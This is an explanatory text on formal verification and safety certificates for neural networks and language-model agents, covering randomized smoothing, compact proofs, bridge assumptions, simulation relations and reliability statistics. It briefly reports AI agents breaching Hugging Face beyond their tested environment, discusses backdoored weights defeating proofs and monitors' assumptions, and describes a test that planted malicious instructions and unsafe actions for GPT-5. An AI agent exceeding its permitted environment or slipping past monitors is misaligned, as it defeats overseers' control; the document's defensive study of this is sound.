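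These attacks require someone to choose the weights maliciously, so they do not show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinarily trained networks. If a buyer trusts the developer, a certificate can include the assumption that the deployed output differs from the exact output y by less than some number δ. A proof that y is at least 0.6 then guarantees a positive deployed output as long as δ is below 0.6. Someone has to establish δ for the deployed network, and the assumption is false for a backdoored network.

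A stronger remedy is to fix the order of operations, precision and rounding rules in deployment and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation then bounds the deployed output correctly. The remedy is difficult to apply on hardware that changes the order of operations between runs, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

### Randomized smoothing

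Bounding every layer of a large network takes a lot of computation or gives imprecise bounds. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network f as a black box and building a new classifier g from it. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when random noise is added to every value in x. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that for the input x*, f returns class A with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x* is less than

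R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Moving the input by a distance d only shifts the distribution of noisy copies. In the worst case, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This worst-case probability remains above 1/2 as long as d is less than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from samples. If f returns A on all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.993, because a lower p would produce this result less than one time in a thousand. With σ = 0.5, R is then about 1.23. Even if f returned A on all of 100,000 copies, R would increase only to about 1.9.

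The confidence level refers to the sampling, so developers who issue 10,000 certificates this way should expect up to about ten to use an estimate of p that is too high. When the estimate is valid, no change smaller than R can alter g's answer, even if an attacker chooses it. The theorem assumes ideal normal noise and exact arithmetic, so it too depends on a premise about rounding.

The guarantee applies to g, so the deployed system has to run f on many noisy copies of each image. This takes more computing time, and because the system only samples the noise, it may occasionally pick the wrong class or have to abstain. More noise increases R for the same p but makes the images harder to classify.

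Some tools in the 2026 competition offered a different statistical guarantee based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past cases to set limits that a new case from the same source will probably fall within. This method scales to larger networks, but its guarantee is about randomly drawn inputs, so it gives little protection against someone who searches for an input that makes the network fail.

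### Compact proofs

A certificate for one ball doesn't show how often a network is right overall. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all inputs. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm a trained network uses by studying its weights. They reasoned that someone who knows the algorithm can prove things about it without trying every input.

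Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and a single attention head, the component that decides which parts of the input to use. They found that the head gives about 3.4 times more weight to a number than to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

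Testing all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, gives the exact accuracy, an average of 99.92 per cent, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. If the network is correct on certain related inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the original input. Checking only these related inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

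The most compact proofs rely on more of the interpretation and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. One of the best took about 2²¹ operations but proved only that accuracy was at least 70.2 per cent. Some others proved a lower limit of only about 0.0003 per cent for networks that were almost always right.

Gross and colleagues attribute much of this loss to small errors that the interpretation does not explain. These errors largely cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show why they don't. In one case, the resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. More layers would give such errors more chances to build up.

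The amount of computation would also be a problem for language models. For the 95.3 per cent proof, it grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. The toy models have 64 tokens. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, has 50,257, and the cube of that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. Longer texts and more layers, which the original argument does not cover, would add to this.

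Later work extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks trained on problems from abstract algebra. The paper's own explanation gave shorter proofs and better bounds on accuracy than an earlier one, which suggests that compact proofs can help judge interpretability research. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that do clock-style arithmetic, including a type of layer in them that previous analyses had left unexplained.

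According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that researchers have had to write them by hand. The paper explores building proofs from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to break a model's internal activity into features shared across its layers. This could reduce the manual work, but a proof would still have to account for whatever the features leave out.

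### Distance and meaning in language models

Some researchers have applied robustness certificates to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next token after small changes to its input. At ε = 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. It multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor of 2, which removed the unsound results that had appeared in tests. A factor of 1.5 would have raised the rate to 54 per cent. If the method's soundness depends on a factor chosen this way, its certificates rest partly on testing.

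Even a sound certificate of this type would guarantee little about the text users might type. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the ε-ball surrounds those numbers. Users can enter only tokens, so a very small ball may contain no text except the original input. A larger ball might include unrelated words but exclude a paraphrase that uses different ones. A small change in an image's brightness usually preserves what it shows, but distance between embeddings is a much less reliable guide to meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes that preserve meaning.

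The safeNLP problems in the 2026 competition are meant to cover a more meaningful region. Their designers collected sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated variants by changing characters, words or whole sentences. They converted each variant into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all variants of a sentence. The task was to prove that a small classifier puts every point in the box in the right class. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 claimed proofs and 662 counterexamples.

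A point in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so it is unclear how many of the 662 counterexamples matter to users. Someone may also phrase the question in a way that none of the variants cover, and the numbers for that phrasing may lie outside the box. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

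The harms are also hard to describe as a set of outputs. A user who wants dangerous instructions can rewrite the whole request, split it over several messages or hide it in a document. The answer may run to thousands of tokens, and whether it is harmful can depend on what the user already knows. A proof that the next token stays the same does not address any of this. A proof about harm would need a formal definition of harmful text. It is easier to specify what the software around a language model may do with the model's output. A proof that a program never deletes a protected file can cover every text the model might produce, and it needs no measure of distance between prompts.

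## Bridge assumptions

A proof that a program never deletes a protected file is about files in a formal model, but an AI agent deletes files on a real disk. In the model, each file might have a path, an owner and a date. To apply the proof, someone has to decide which observations of the disk show that the model's statements are true of it.

A bridge assumption makes that connection. Its exact form is

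if someone makes observation O under conditions C, then the real system satisfies predicate P

Suppose an agent may delete only files that belong to its user, Anna. P is the model's statement owner(f) = Anna. O is a directory listing that shows Anna as f's owner. C might require that the listing is current and that nobody changes the owner between the listing and the deletion. If a colleague takes over the file in that interval, the listing was accurate, but P is false by the time the agent acts.

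"The agent never deletes a file that Anna does not own" is a specification, because it states what people want. Lean's rule that two propositions are equal if each implies the other is an axiom of the logic, so no discovery about Anna's disk could refute it. The listing is a measurement, which records that Anna's name appeared next to the file at 10:02. Only the bridge assumption connects that record to the predicate in the proof.

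To discharge P this way, engineers have to know that O happened, that C held and that the conditional is true. They can usually tell from a log whether O happened. Adding conditions to C makes the conditional easier to believe but gives the engineers more to check. If C required that no other program was running on the computer, the listing would be very reliable evidence, but the agent could almost never use it. If C included P itself, the conditional would be trivially true and the listing would add nothing.

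### Correspondence rules in the philosophy of science

Philosophers faced this problem earlier, in physics. In the early and mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap, Ernest Nagel, Hans Reichenbach and other logical empiricists tried to write scientific theories as formal systems. According to the encyclopedia article *Theories and Theoretical Terms*, they divided a theory's vocabulary into observation terms, such as "pointer", and theoretical terms, such as "electron". Some axioms contained only theoretical terms. Others, called correspondence rules or bridge principles, contained both kinds and connected the theory to what people can observe.

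Carnap originally hoped to define every theoretical term through observations. For temperature, the definition would be

x has temperature t if and only if (if x touches a thermometer, the thermometer reads t)

If "the coffee is at 20 degrees" is defined as "if a thermometer touches the coffee, it reads 20", then coffee that never touches a thermometer is at 20 degrees, and also at 90, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A stricter reading of "if" that also requires the contact to happen would mean that only things touching a thermometer have a temperature. Someone formalising AI safety could make Carnap's mistake by defining a reliable model as one that passes the test if anyone runs it, since every untested model would then be reliable. A bridge assumption avoids this because it supports no conclusion about a system until someone has made the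 observation.

On the usual account, Carnap later replaced explicit definitions with weaker rules that only partly fix the meaning of theoretical terms. *Two Constants in Carnap's View on Scientific Theories* (Lutz 2020) argues that Carnap had implicitly held from the start that observation terms can be defined through theoretical ones but not the reverse. Sensors have a similar asymmetry. Engineers who know how a sensor works can predict its reading from the true distance to a wall, but they may not be able to infer the distance from the reading, because several distances may produce the same one.

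The philosopher Frederick Suppe concluded that correspondence rules are auxiliary assumptions about how to apply a theory, not part of the theory itself, partly because a theory should not change whenever someone invents a new instrument. For the same reason, it makes sense to put bridge assumptions in the list A rather than among the axioms of T. A better way to find out who owns a file should not require a new theorem about the agent. A false bridge assumption among the axioms could also make T inconsistent, whereas in A it would only prevent the theorem from applying.

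The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains a circularity that Joseph Sneed described in 1971. A gas thermometer relies on the law that the volume of a gas changes in proportion to its temperature. Testing that law requires measuring temperature, and any other thermometer relies on another law that raises the same difficulty. AI developers face a similar circularity when they use one language model to judge another. The verdict is evidence only if the judge can recognise the property being tested, and a third model used to check the judge would need the same check.

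Nancy Cartwright and others objected that background assumptions are rarely, if ever, enough to deduce a concrete experimental result from a theory. If they are right, C will seldom list every condition that matters, so some doubt about the conditional remains even after engineers have checked every item in C.

### Five kinds of bridge assumption

The bridge assumptions in arguments about AI safety are of five main kinds:

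- Measurement: a test score stands for a property.
- Correspondence: the real system can do nothing that its model cannot.
- Coverage: the model represents every relevant effect.
- Distribution: the situations in use resemble those in testing.
- Stability: the system has not changed since the proof.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical tool whose measurement assumption fails. The tool splits its recommendation into separate claims, scores how well the retrieved documents support each one, and reports 95 per cent support overall. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the range that the drug's label permits, but the retrieved label contradicts this. Even if the score measures support accurately, it does not measure agreement with the sources, because it ignores contradictions.

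Suppose the developers add a score for contradictions, and a hospital finds that the scores agree with its pharmacists' judgements on a set of drug labels. Doctors then start using the tool on discharge letters full of abbreviations. The measurement assumption was true for the labels, but the hospital also needs a distribution assumption to extend it to the letters. If the tool misreads the abbreviations, that assumption is false, and the hospital cannot detect this from the label results.

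The stability assumption can fail even if doctors use the tool only on labels. The vendor might replace the scoring model with a newer one under the same name. Engineers can detect some changes by comparing the hash of the network parameter file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the one they recorded at the time of the proof. A match is strong evidence that the parameters are the same, but it does not cover the software libraries, the hardware or the documents that the tool retrieves. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also behave differently a month later, even if its parameters have not changed.

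### Simulation relations

Correspondence is the kind that most resembles a mathematical claim, and between two models engineers can prove it. Let M be the simple model that a safety proof is about, and N a more detailed one. Each has a set of states, some of them initial, and a set of possible steps from one state to another. A simulation relation is a relation R between the states of N and those of M with three properties:

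1. R relates every initial state of N to some initial state of M.
2. If R relates s to m, and N can step from s to s′, then M can step from m to some m′ such that R relates s′ to m′.
3. If R relates s to m, and s is a violation, then m is a violation too.

Every run of N has a matching run of M, by induction on the number of steps. If M can never reach a violation, N can't either, so a proof that the simple model is safe also covers the detailed one.

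Suppose a gate limits an agent to five deletions. M has one variable, k, the number of files deleted so far, which starts at 0. In each step, k stays the same or, if it is below 5, rises by 1. A violation is k > 5, which never occurs in M.

N describes the gate's code and the files. The code keeps a counter c. It allows a delete command only if c is below 5, and then adds 1 to c. A violation in N is a state with more than five files missing. Let R relate a state of N to k if c = k and exactly k files are missing. At the start, c and k are both 0 and no files are missing. When the agent reads a file, nothing changes and M keeps k the same. When it deletes a file, c and the number of missing files rise by 1, and M can match this because k was below 5. The last property holds because k equals the number of missing files. R is therefore a simulation relation, and N never violates the limit.

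Now a programmer adds a command that deletes a whole folder, and the gate counts it as one deletion. If c is 4 and the agent deletes a folder of three files, c becomes 5 but seven files are missing. R does not relate this state to any value of k, so the proof fails at the second property. No other relation would work either, because N can now violate the limit and M cannot. The programmer learns from the failed proof that the simple model no longer fits the code.

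The same method can't show that a real disk does only what N allows. Engineers can prove the second property, which concerns every step N can take, because N's definition determines all of those steps. A disk has a manual and a record of its past behavior, but no definition limits what it may do next. If an engineer writes down all the disk's possible steps, the result is a third model, L. The engineer may be able to prove a simulation between L and N, but whether the disk does only what L allows is still an open question. Because R relates mathematical states, the engineer also needs another bridge assumption to determine which of those states the disk is in.

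Adding a model like L can still be worthwhile. For example, CompCert's theorem connects a C program to assembly code. The remaining correspondence assumption is then about how a processor executes assembly code, which manufacturers design and test for, rather than what an arbitrary compiler does.

The correspondence between a model and the real system can fail because of features the model's designer never considered. For example, a model might treat every path as a separate file, but on many real systems a path can be a link to a file somewhere else. An agent that edits a path inside its permitted folder might then change a file outside it, while the outside file stays unchanged in the model. Observing one such case refutes the correspondence assumption, but a record without any failures cannot prove it.

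The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a failure of correspondence, because a tested environment could do more than its description allowed. Kang and Kim point out that a valid proof about that description would not have prevented the breach. They note that a monitor around a program needs the same kind of assumption. Even if engineers can list every way out and check that each one passes through the monitor, they still have to know that the list matches the deployed system. Kang and Kim add that nobody can take this match for granted, the way mathematicians take the consistency of their theory for granted, because attackers test it on each deployed system.

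### Effects that a model leaves out

A simulation relation compares only what the two models represent. In the example, M and N both count missing files. An agent that emails a confidential file to a stranger deletes nothing, so M can match this step by leaving k unchanged. The simulation therefore holds even though someone has been harmed.

This is a failure of coverage, like the fire exit missing from the delivery robot's model. One of Koomullil's worked examples describes each file by its path, timestamp, content and owner. This is enough to show when an agent overwrites a file, but not to represent an email it sends. Adding outgoing messages would fix this gap but might leave others, such as a full disk that stops another program from saving its work.

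Correspondence and coverage can fail separately. A model may predict every change to the files correctly but omit messages altogether, or it may include messages but wrongly assume that each one goes only to the address the agent typed. Engineers can notice a failed prediction, but comparing the model with the log will not reveal an omitted effect if the log also records only files.

### Koomullil's four tiers of assumptions

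Koomullil, who works at a company called Ascendr, has proposed certificates in Lean for systems built around a language model. The certificates do not verify the language model. They cover calculations on its output, such as adding up support scores or checking whether an agent may delete a file. Koomullil accepts that every such guarantee is conditional, and wants the conditions to be "named, machine-auditable, and rejectable". The framework sorts them into four tiers:

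1. Lean's three standard axioms.
2. Standard mathematical theorems that Lean's library does not yet contain in a suitable form.
3. Assumptions about cryptography and about whether software gives the same output each time.
4. Judgements by AI models or people, which Koomullil calls oracles.

Koomullil expects the second and third tiers to disappear as Lean's libraries grow. This is reasonable for the second tier, whose theorems already have proofs, but too optimistic for the third. One third-tier assumption is that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Koomullil expects to derive this from Lean's own axioms once someone formalises a hash function such as SHA-256, but a formal definition would not prove that collisions are hard to find. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Another third-tier assumption is that the algorithm producing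 the language model's text is deterministic. For a deployed system this is a bridge assumption, and the network whose answers changed with the batch size shows how it can fail.

The fourth tier has five oracles. They assume that

- lists of rewordings and of changes in meaning are correctly labelled,
- scores for support and contradiction are correct,
- the list of claims extracted from an answer is faithful to it,
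- the confidence attached to each step of reasoning does not exceed the probability that the step is correct, and
- repeated samples from the model are independent.

Koomullil asks deployers to keep evidence for each oracle, state the inputs it is valid for, and recheck it on a schedule. For the support scores, this means correctly labelled examples from the relevant field, limits on which documents the system may retrieve, and a recheck every month and whenever the documents or the scoring model change. The labelled examples support a measurement assumption, the limits address a distribution assumption, and the schedule addresses a stability assumption. The oracle for extracted claims is partly about coverage, because the system never checks a claim that is missing from the list.

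The definitions in the certificates for agents include the assumption that a real file system behaves like its formal model. No oracle states this assumption, so an auditor who looks only at the list of oracles would miss it.

### What the absence of axioms shows

Koomullil used Lean's built-in command to list the axioms behind 46 declarations, including theorems and definitions. Seventeen depend on no axioms, and the other 29 use only Lean's standard axioms and the declared assumptions. None uses Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or the shortcut that requires trusting compiled code.

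The 17 include all the declarations for agent actions. In these certificates, each action has a precondition and a postcondition, both written as formal predicates. For a deletion, the precondition might be that the file exists, belongs to the user, is more than 30 days old and lies inside the sandbox. A certificate for a series of actions proves that every step meets its conditions and starts from the state that the previous step produced.

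Koomullil describes the absence of axioms as the strongest possible status, in which the guarantee depends only on the Lean kernel, but adds an important qualification. The absence of axioms shows that the proof has no hidden mathematical assumptions, but people wrote predicates such as "owner = user", and these may fail to capture real ownership. The theorem would still have no axioms if a developer let the agent fill in the owner field.

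The number of axioms therefore depends partly on where a developer puts the assumptions. Moving an assumption from a named axiom into a definition lowers the count without making the system safer. The certificates that check a model's claims against documents name two oracles, so they look more conditional than the certificates for agents, but an auditor can find their main assumptions more easily.

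Koomullil tested the agent certificates in a file sandbox, with GPT-5 choosing the actions. Koomullil originally planned to plant malicious instructions in what the agent read, but GPT-5 refused to follow more than 95 per cent of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs. The gate that checks preconditions blocked 12, and a simpler gate that searches for forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither gate blocked any of 6 destructive but permitted actions.

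The 67 per cent result missed the 95 per cent target Koomullil had set. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other action that got through was an attempt to move a recently modified file. The task's rule for moving files did not check when they were last modified.

The theorem held throughout, because every action that passed met the declared conditions. It would also have held if no conditions had been declared and the gate had let all 18 actions through. The experiment therefore tested only the choice of conditions, and it was small, with five tasks and hand-picked unsafe actions. An agent that searches for missing conditions could find others.

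### Support scores

Another of Koomullil's pilots tested the certificate for claims and documents on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers often combine facts from several passages. The system splits an answer into claims and uses GPT-5 to score whether the passages support or contradict each one. It releases the answer only if enough of the claims, by weight, are supported and the share of contradicted claims is below a limit. Claims that the passages both support and contradict count as contradicted. A proof in Lean shows that no released answer exceeds the limit. This follows directly from the release rule, and the proof takes the scores as given.

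The system blocked all 264 answers into which Koomullil had inserted a contradiction, and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of 203 unaltered answers. With the same theorem but a different measurement, in which GPT-5 scored each passage separately instead of reading them together, the rate of wrong blocks rose to 35.0 per cent, because no single passage supported a claim that combined facts from several.

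The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Koomullil kept an altered answer in the test only if at least two of three AI judges, one of them GPT-5, agreed that it contained a contradiction, so the test probably contained few contradictions that GPT-5 tends to miss. This was also the pilot's third round, and Koomullil had rewritten three of its six hypotheses after earlier rounds. A simpler rule that checked only for contradictions caught 97.7 per cent and wrongly blocked 4.4 per cent, so the full system's advantage on this test was small.

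### A premise that depends on the input

The remaining pilots concern search. A search system can use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text x into a vector E(x) of length 1, and compare it with the vector d of each document. The inner product ⟨E(x), d⟩ measures their similarity. Let R_inv be the largest distance that any rewording on a given list moves the vector for x. Koomullil proves in Lean that, for every rewording x′ on the list and every document vector d of length 1,

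|⟨E(x′), d⟩ − ⟨E(x), d⟩| ≤ R_inv

Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.84 to a question, and the system retrieves documents with a similarity of at least 0.70. If R_inv is 0.10, the document's similarity to every listed rewording is at least 0.74, so the system still retrieves it. If R_inv is 0.35, the similarity could fall to 0.49, so the theorem does not guarantee retrieval. The theorem does not cover rewordings missing from the list.

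An encoder that gives every text the same vector has an R_inv of zero but is useless for search. Koomullil therefore adds a requirement that every listed change of meaning moves the vector further than every listed rewording. Let R_sig be the smallest distance that any listed change of meaning moves it. The requirement is

Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv² > 0

Koomullil sometimes calls this inequality the certificate's premise, but the proved bound does not need it, as the paper also states. The inequality is a premise of the further conclusion that the encoder distinguishes a new meaning from new wording.

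Koomullil first tested short questions from HotpotQA, then longer paragraphs from the same source. For each short question, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 versions with a different meaning, and three other language models checked the labels. The pilots used two encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the openly available mpnet.

| | 209 short questions | 64 long paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
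| Δ² > 0, OpenAI encoder | 29.7% | 100% |
| Δ² > 0, mpnet | 19.6% | 98.4% |
| Rewordings that changed the top ten documents, OpenAI encoder | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Rewordings that changed the top ten documents, mpnet | 84.8% | 73.3% |

The bound was valid in both columns, but the inequality usually failed for short questions and almost always held for long paragraphs. Koomullil's explanation is that these encoders respond mainly to the surface form of a short text. Adding "not" changes the text by only one word but may reverse its meaning, while a harmless paraphrase can replace most of the words and move the vector further.

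How often the inequality held also depended on the type of edit. When the rewordings changed only spacing, capitals and punctuation, and the changes of meaning swapped one name for another, it held for 96.7 per cent of short questions with the OpenAI encoder. When the rewordings were full paraphrases and the changes of meaning altered a single detail, such as a date, it held for 45.0 per cent. Koomullil chose these comparisons after seeing the overall result and treats them as hypotheses for later tests.

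The long texts were also paragraphs rather than questions and contained more names and facts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. A developer who tested only paragraphs and then deployed the encoder for short questions would be relying on a false assumption about the input distribution, even though the theorem is valid in both settings.

Another bridge assumption is that the labels match human judgment. The three judging models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.887 for each pair, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the labels were consistent, but not that people would agree with them. One of the judges was also a smaller version of the model that wrote the edits.

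The last two rows of the table matter most for stable search results. Even for long paragraphs, where the inequality almost always held, most rewordings changed which documents ranked in the top ten. The certificate's bound was also a poor predictor of which rewordings would do this. To promise a user the same documents after a rewording, a developer would need a predicate about the ranking itself and evidence that the deployed system satisfies it.

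## Evidence that the premises hold

Koomullil's inequality held for some kinds of text but not others, so a developer would have to test it on the texts in question to know whether it held. Most bridge assumptions also need evidence from testing. Typically, engineers try the system many times, see no violation, and then have to decide how strong a claim this supports.

### Trials without a failure

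Suppose engineers want to support the premise that the delivery robot's brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s². They let it stop 300 times on the floors where it will work, and the brakes reach 1 m/s² every time. Let p be the unknown probability that the brakes fall short on any one stop. If the stops are independent, the probability of n stops without a shortfall is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p increases. For an upper bound, the engineers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

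(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 300 clean stops, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the brakes fall short on at most 1 per cent of stops. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean stops.

A single shortfall raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers need roughly 475 stops instead of 300 to support the same bound of 1 per cent. If they repair the brakes and start again, the earlier stops no longer count.

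The 95 per cent describes the test, not this particular robot. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that it typically means a system worse than the bound has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Suppose that out of 100 robot designs, 90 have brakes that fall short on just over 1 per cent of stops and 10 have brakes that never do. About 4 of the 90 bad designs and all 10 good ones would pass, so nearly 30 per cent of the designs that passed would be bad.

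### Adding up the doubts about the robot

The proof that the robot brakes in time has five premises. If a mechanical governor limits the robot's speed, and the corridor contains only fixed obstacles, which the robot always approaches from far enough away, three premises remain to be tested: the braking rate, the delay and the sensor error. The engineers test each one 300 times without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance that it fails in any one stop.

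The guarantee may lapse if any of the three premises is false. Each is false on at most 1 per cent of stops, so the guarantee may lapse on up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 per cent of stops, whether or not the faults tend to occur together. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 15 per cent. Confidence in the 3 per cent figure may therefore be as low as 85 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for each bound. The proof is exact, so all of this doubt comes from the premises. If the robot makes 200 stops a day, the engineers cannot rule out an average of six lapses a day.

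To bring the total down to 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 1,230 clean trials of each premise. Measuring all three premises on the same stops takes fewer trials. If all three hold on each of 300 stops, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 1 per cent on the chance that at least one is false. However, testing them together requires a finished robot on real floors, whereas engineers can test brakes and sensors separately before they build the robot.

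A lapse does not always cause a collision. For example, if the brakes reach only 0.99 m/s², the robot needs 2.02 + 0.4 = 2.42 m to stop. When the sensor is exactly right, the obstacle is 2.5 m away, so the robot stops 8 cm short of it. If the proof and its definitions are right, a collision cannot happen without a lapse, so 3 per cent is also an upper bound on the collision rate. The true collision rate may be far lower, but these trials do not show how much lower.

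### Very low failure rates

Aviation requires far lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing to support the claim that a system meets this requirement.

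In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what such tests would involve. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure per 10¹⁰ hours. Someone testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years, and they noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

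They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception does not cover a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second. It also helps little with an AI agent that works on each task for hours, because each trial takes hours too.

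Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard statistical model to data from six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last fault that needed fixing. The answers ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

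The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Strigini (2021) quotes a RAND calculation that 95 per cent confidence in a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile would require 275 million miles of test driving. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that how low a failure probability testing can support depends on the system and the budget. They denied having set a fixed limit, although some readers took the 1993 papers to mean that nobody can ever support a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Faster computers had made it feasible to run many more tests in simulation, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or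 wrong is reliable.

### What earlier beliefs can add

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution that represents what an assessor believes before the test, and then updates it with the results. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

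t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who concludes after only 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially have believed this before the test. Nearly all the support for such a claim must come from other evidence, such as the design, the record of similar systems or a proof.

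In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat a proof as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults at all, rather than for a particular failure rate. They also complain that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, although such records would help assessors put a figure on this probability.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, brought the two kinds of evidence together. Suppose a proof makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that the robot's braking program never fails, and the assessor has no idea how often it fails otherwise. Call this unknown rate q. After 300 clean trials, the probability that the next one fails is

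0.1 q (1 − q)³⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1 (1 − q)³⁰⁰)

The probability of failure on the next trial is highest, at about 1 in 7,600, when q is about 1 in 290. A much larger q would probably have produced a failure during the trials, and with a much smaller q failures would be very rare. Without the proof, an assessor who knew only that 300 trials had passed without failure would estimate the probability of failure on the next trial at about 1 in 300.

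This search for the worst case is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for an assessor who can state only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges. Salako and Muhammad caution that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

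The remaining 10 per cent can easily dominate the result. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who has 90 per cent trust in a "proved" mishap probability of 10⁻⁷ and fears that it is 10⁻² otherwise. The average is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is ten thousand times worse than the proved figure. He suggests looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. If other facts guaranteed 10⁻⁴ in that case, the average would fall to about 10⁻⁵. A more elaborate proof of the main claim would achieve much less if the doubt concerned its premises.

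### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations depend on how the trials relate to each other, and the robot's trials may be far from independent. If a cleaner mops a corridor, for example, the brakes fall short on every stop until the floor dries.

Salako and Zhao represent this with two numbers. The overall failure probability is x, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. When λ equals x, the trials are independent. In general, the probability of n trials without a failure is

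(1 − x) (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If x is 1 per cent and the trials are independent, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. If λ is 90 per cent, so that failures come in clusters, the chance rises to 73 per cent, and the engineers would need nearly 3,000 clean stops to get the evidence that 300 independent ones would give. If λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x, and extra trials add no evidence. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have almost a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

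Even slight doubts about independence can matter. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that successes and failures tend to cluster. In the worst case, as clean tests accumulated, the assessors' confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 rose at first and then fell towards zero. It fell because even a good system should eventually fail once if its trials are independent, whereas a system with perfectly correlated results can pass for ever. A very long clean run therefore begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. Preliminary results suggested that the effect is much weaker if the assessor also thinks the software might have no faults, which is the kind of belief a proof can support.

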